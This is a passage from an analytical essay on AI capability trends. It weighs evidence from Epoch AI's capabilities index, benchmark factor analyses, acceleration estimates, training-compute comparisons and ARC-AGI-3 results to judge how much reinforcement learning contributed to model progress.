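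The index would produce a single number for each model even if models' abilities had become very uneven. Principal component analysis gives an idea of how much that number leaves out. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

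Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to the scores behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was much smaller and hard to distinguish from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest values, while OpenAI's models had the five lowest.

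This second component seems to reflect what each company chose to work on. It doesn't separate reasoning models from the rest. GPT-4o, which answers straight away, and GPT-5, which can reason at length, are at the same end.

The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. The essay takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The mixed results of controlled transfer experiments suggest something between the two worlds.

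The common factor might also mostly measure size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This removed the dominant factor and better predicted scores on tests left out of the fit. If general capability were just model size, RL couldn't raise it, because RL adds no parameters.

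### Whether the gains have become narrower

If RL mainly improved mathematics and code, scores on different tests should have become less closely related. Krakauer (2026) looked for this change in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* by repeating the component analysis for four periods, using scores on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

| Period | Models | Average correlation between tests | Share of variation in first component |
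|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last two columns are closely linked. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, this gives 92.5%. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, given enough models to measure the correlations accurately.

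Krakauer concludes that generality peaked when all the companies were scaling up similar models, then declined as they specialised. The fall to 64% coincides with the release of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which would fit the idea that RL brings narrower gains.

However, four models are far too few to establish this, and Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test can't be applied to the last period. In the test for the previous period, which had seven models, randomly shuffled scores produced a share of at least 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a share more often with only four models, so the last period's figure is compatible with a strong common factor or with none.

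The better-supported decline happened too early for reasoning models to have caused it. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, the science test, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. The third period ended just as OpenAI released o1-preview. Krakauer suggests that companies had already begun to develop their models differently, using mixtures of experts and training specially for code.

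The choice of tests may also have lowered the correlations. Once most leading models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, so they don't predict well how models will rank on other tests. Krakauer describes this problem himself, and it would have been worst in the last period because all four tests were old by then.

When he pooled models from all periods, the decline almost disappeared. On the four tests, the first component's share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. But pooling exaggerates generality, for the same reason that comparing GPT-2 with Claude Opus 4.5 does. When he removed the general improvement over time, the share on five tests fell from 90% to 77%, which is still a large common factor.

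Krakauer also reports that strengths trade off against each other once the common factor is removed. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests then became negative, with an average of −0.24. Much of this probably follows from the arithmetic. The common factor gave the five tests almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting a student's average mark from each of five marks. The remainders must add up to zero, so a high one must be offset by low ones. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, even without a real trade-off.

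The study therefore gives little reason to think that RL has narrowed the gains, but it includes too few models to rule this out.

### When progress sped up

Epoch AI has tested in several ways whether the index's growth rate changed. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the point where the lines meet and by 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although the two slopes give 85%. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

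The best estimate of the bend's date was 8 April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, after the interval ended, which at first sight counts against reasoning RL as the cause.

But the method may have put the bend too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump and has to start the steeper line earlier instead. A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, fits one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to the rest. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, and the reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher when reasoning models appeared. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in about February 2024. The earlier method could therefore have shown a jump in September 2024 as a bend that spring.

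Progress also seems to have sped up among models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, which is a better reason to doubt that RL caused the whole acceleration. The highest score among these models rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, reaching 137.6 with GPT‑4.5. That is about 11 points a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models.

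The exact rates are uncertain, since the 90% interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. Later models may also have had some reasoning RL, because Epoch AI sorts models by a simple rule and the companies disclose little. Even so, better pretraining, better data or other kinds of training probably contributed to the faster progress in 2024.

Later data can't settle how much reasoning training contributed to progress at the frontier, because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT‑4.5 as a reasoning model. That leaves no separate series of non-reasoning models for comparison.

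#### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible growth curves on each of four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and other models worked best overall for three of them: the index, a combined mathematics score, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. On these measures, reasoning models showed an initial jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models.

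The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without any outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their RL on this kind of work. If so, RL on other programming tasks did not noticeably speed up progress on these fairly similar ones. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

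The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. Tasks without such a check may have improved less. Epoch AI notes that more RL, more inference compute and visible chains of reasoning arrived within a few months of one another. Even for individual models, Ho and Berg disagreed with Ord about how to divide the gains between training and longer answers.

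*General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, raises two further problems with the index. First, the distance between two points on it depends on the statistical model's assumptions, much as a 15-point gap in IQ needn't mean the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. Second, the choice of benchmarks depends on what models can do. If people write new tests mainly for skills that have just begun to improve, such as long programming tasks, the index may rise faster even if models aren't improving faster in general.

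#### Readings from 2026

The record continued to rise, from 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it that month.

Epoch AI's trend line predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The new record is at the upper edge of what a steady trend would produce. The record and the prediction may not be exactly comparable, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. For example, Globaia gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, while the September data gave it 126.

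Globaia summarises a study that METR carried out inside Anthropic and reported in November. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models improved by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and 29 points a year since then. That is a 1.9-fold speed-up, which fell to 1.4-fold when other companies' models were included. METR judged that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

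If METR is right, the effect of RL is even harder to isolate. RL probably made models better at programming, and researchers now use those models to improve every part of training, including pretraining, so some of the benefit of RL would appear as better pretraining. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published figures in November showing that the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time.

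### More pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning

In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining than GPT-4o, and o1, which had far more reasoning RL and probably started from GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a pair similar to GPT-4o and o1, and more is known about how they were trained. The next table gives these models' scores on the index, with 90% intervals, and the time horizons that Epoch AI took from METR.

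| Model | Released | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 129.4 (125.0–131.2) | 9 minutes |
| GPT‑4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | not listed |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 39 minutes |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.5 (138.6–142.8) | not listed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 18 minutes |
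| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 27 minutes |

More pretraining clearly helped, since GPT-4.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-4o. But o1 scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4o, even though Ho and Berg thought that turning GPT-4o into o1 had probably added less than 20% to its training compute. The index doesn't adjust for answer length, so o1's lead includes the benefit of thinking for longer.

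A higher index score doesn't require more factual knowledge. The small model o3-mini scored about 4 points above GPT‑4.5, although GPT‑4.5 answered far more of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly. So the common factor isn't just a stand-in for size or stored facts, though it may have been among the models in Kearns's data.

The result also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. The benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component test science, programming, mathematics and puzzles, and none mainly tests obscure facts. GPT‑4.5 might have come out ahead if half of the benchmarks had been like SimpleQA. Such an index measures general problem-solving better than it measures everything a user might want from a model.

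DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow the cleanest comparison because they share the same pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more total training compute than V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher, slightly more than a year of progress on Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models. None of this gain came from additional pretraining, but RL alone can't account for all of it, because DeepSeek also used SFT and R1 writes much longer answers.

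#### Compute and GPT-5

GPT-5 scored higher than o1, probably with a modest amount of training. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and that training GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, a third of the figure calculated earlier from Ord's guesses. If GPT‑4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as Ord suggests, it used about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. GPT-5 would then have scored 12 points higher than GPT‑4.5 with around a third of the compute.

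It is far from certain that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 ranges from $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the upper end matches the estimate for GPT-4.5. A figure below GPT-4.5's would make sense if RL was still a small enough part of the total that OpenAI could increase it without adding much compute.

More compute for RL doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, and judging by xAI's launch chart, about half of that compute went to RL. Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the index, 3 points below GPT-5. Training methods, data and practice problems differ between companies and evidently matter a great deal.

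### Tasks that need few stored facts

Scores on mathematics and programming tests can rise because a model has practised similar problems. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is meant to avoid this by using unfamiliar interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games.

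The best AI score at launch was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores are broadly comparable because the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

Storing more facts can't explain this rise, because the games were invented for the test and no fact about the world reveals their rules. The results are also evidence against the view that newer models improved only at mathematics and programming. They are weaker evidence that skills transferred from those subjects, because developers could have built similar games for RL training, and outsiders don't know whether they did.

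It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much RL contributed. Different companies set the first and last records, and Anthropic could have changed pretraining, RL and the handling of long inputs between its two models. The harness also affects the score. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% without any further training when run with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

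The jump in score also makes the models' improvement look more sudden than it was. Claude Opus 4.6 has 155.0 points on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Opus 5, released less than six months later, has 161.6. That gain of 6.6 points is almost exactly the usual rate of 14 points a year. On a test that requires many correct steps in a row, steady improvement can leave the score near zero for a long time and then raise it very quickly.

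By contrast, Li found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that newer open models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This result and the ARC-AGI-3 records fit the idea that problem-solving has improved much faster than the number of facts a model of a given size can hold. However, Li compared open models of known size, while the ARC-AGI-3 records belong to commercial models whose sizes are secret.

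Progress on unfamiliar games has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and reported that they struggled to do so. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so newer models may do better.
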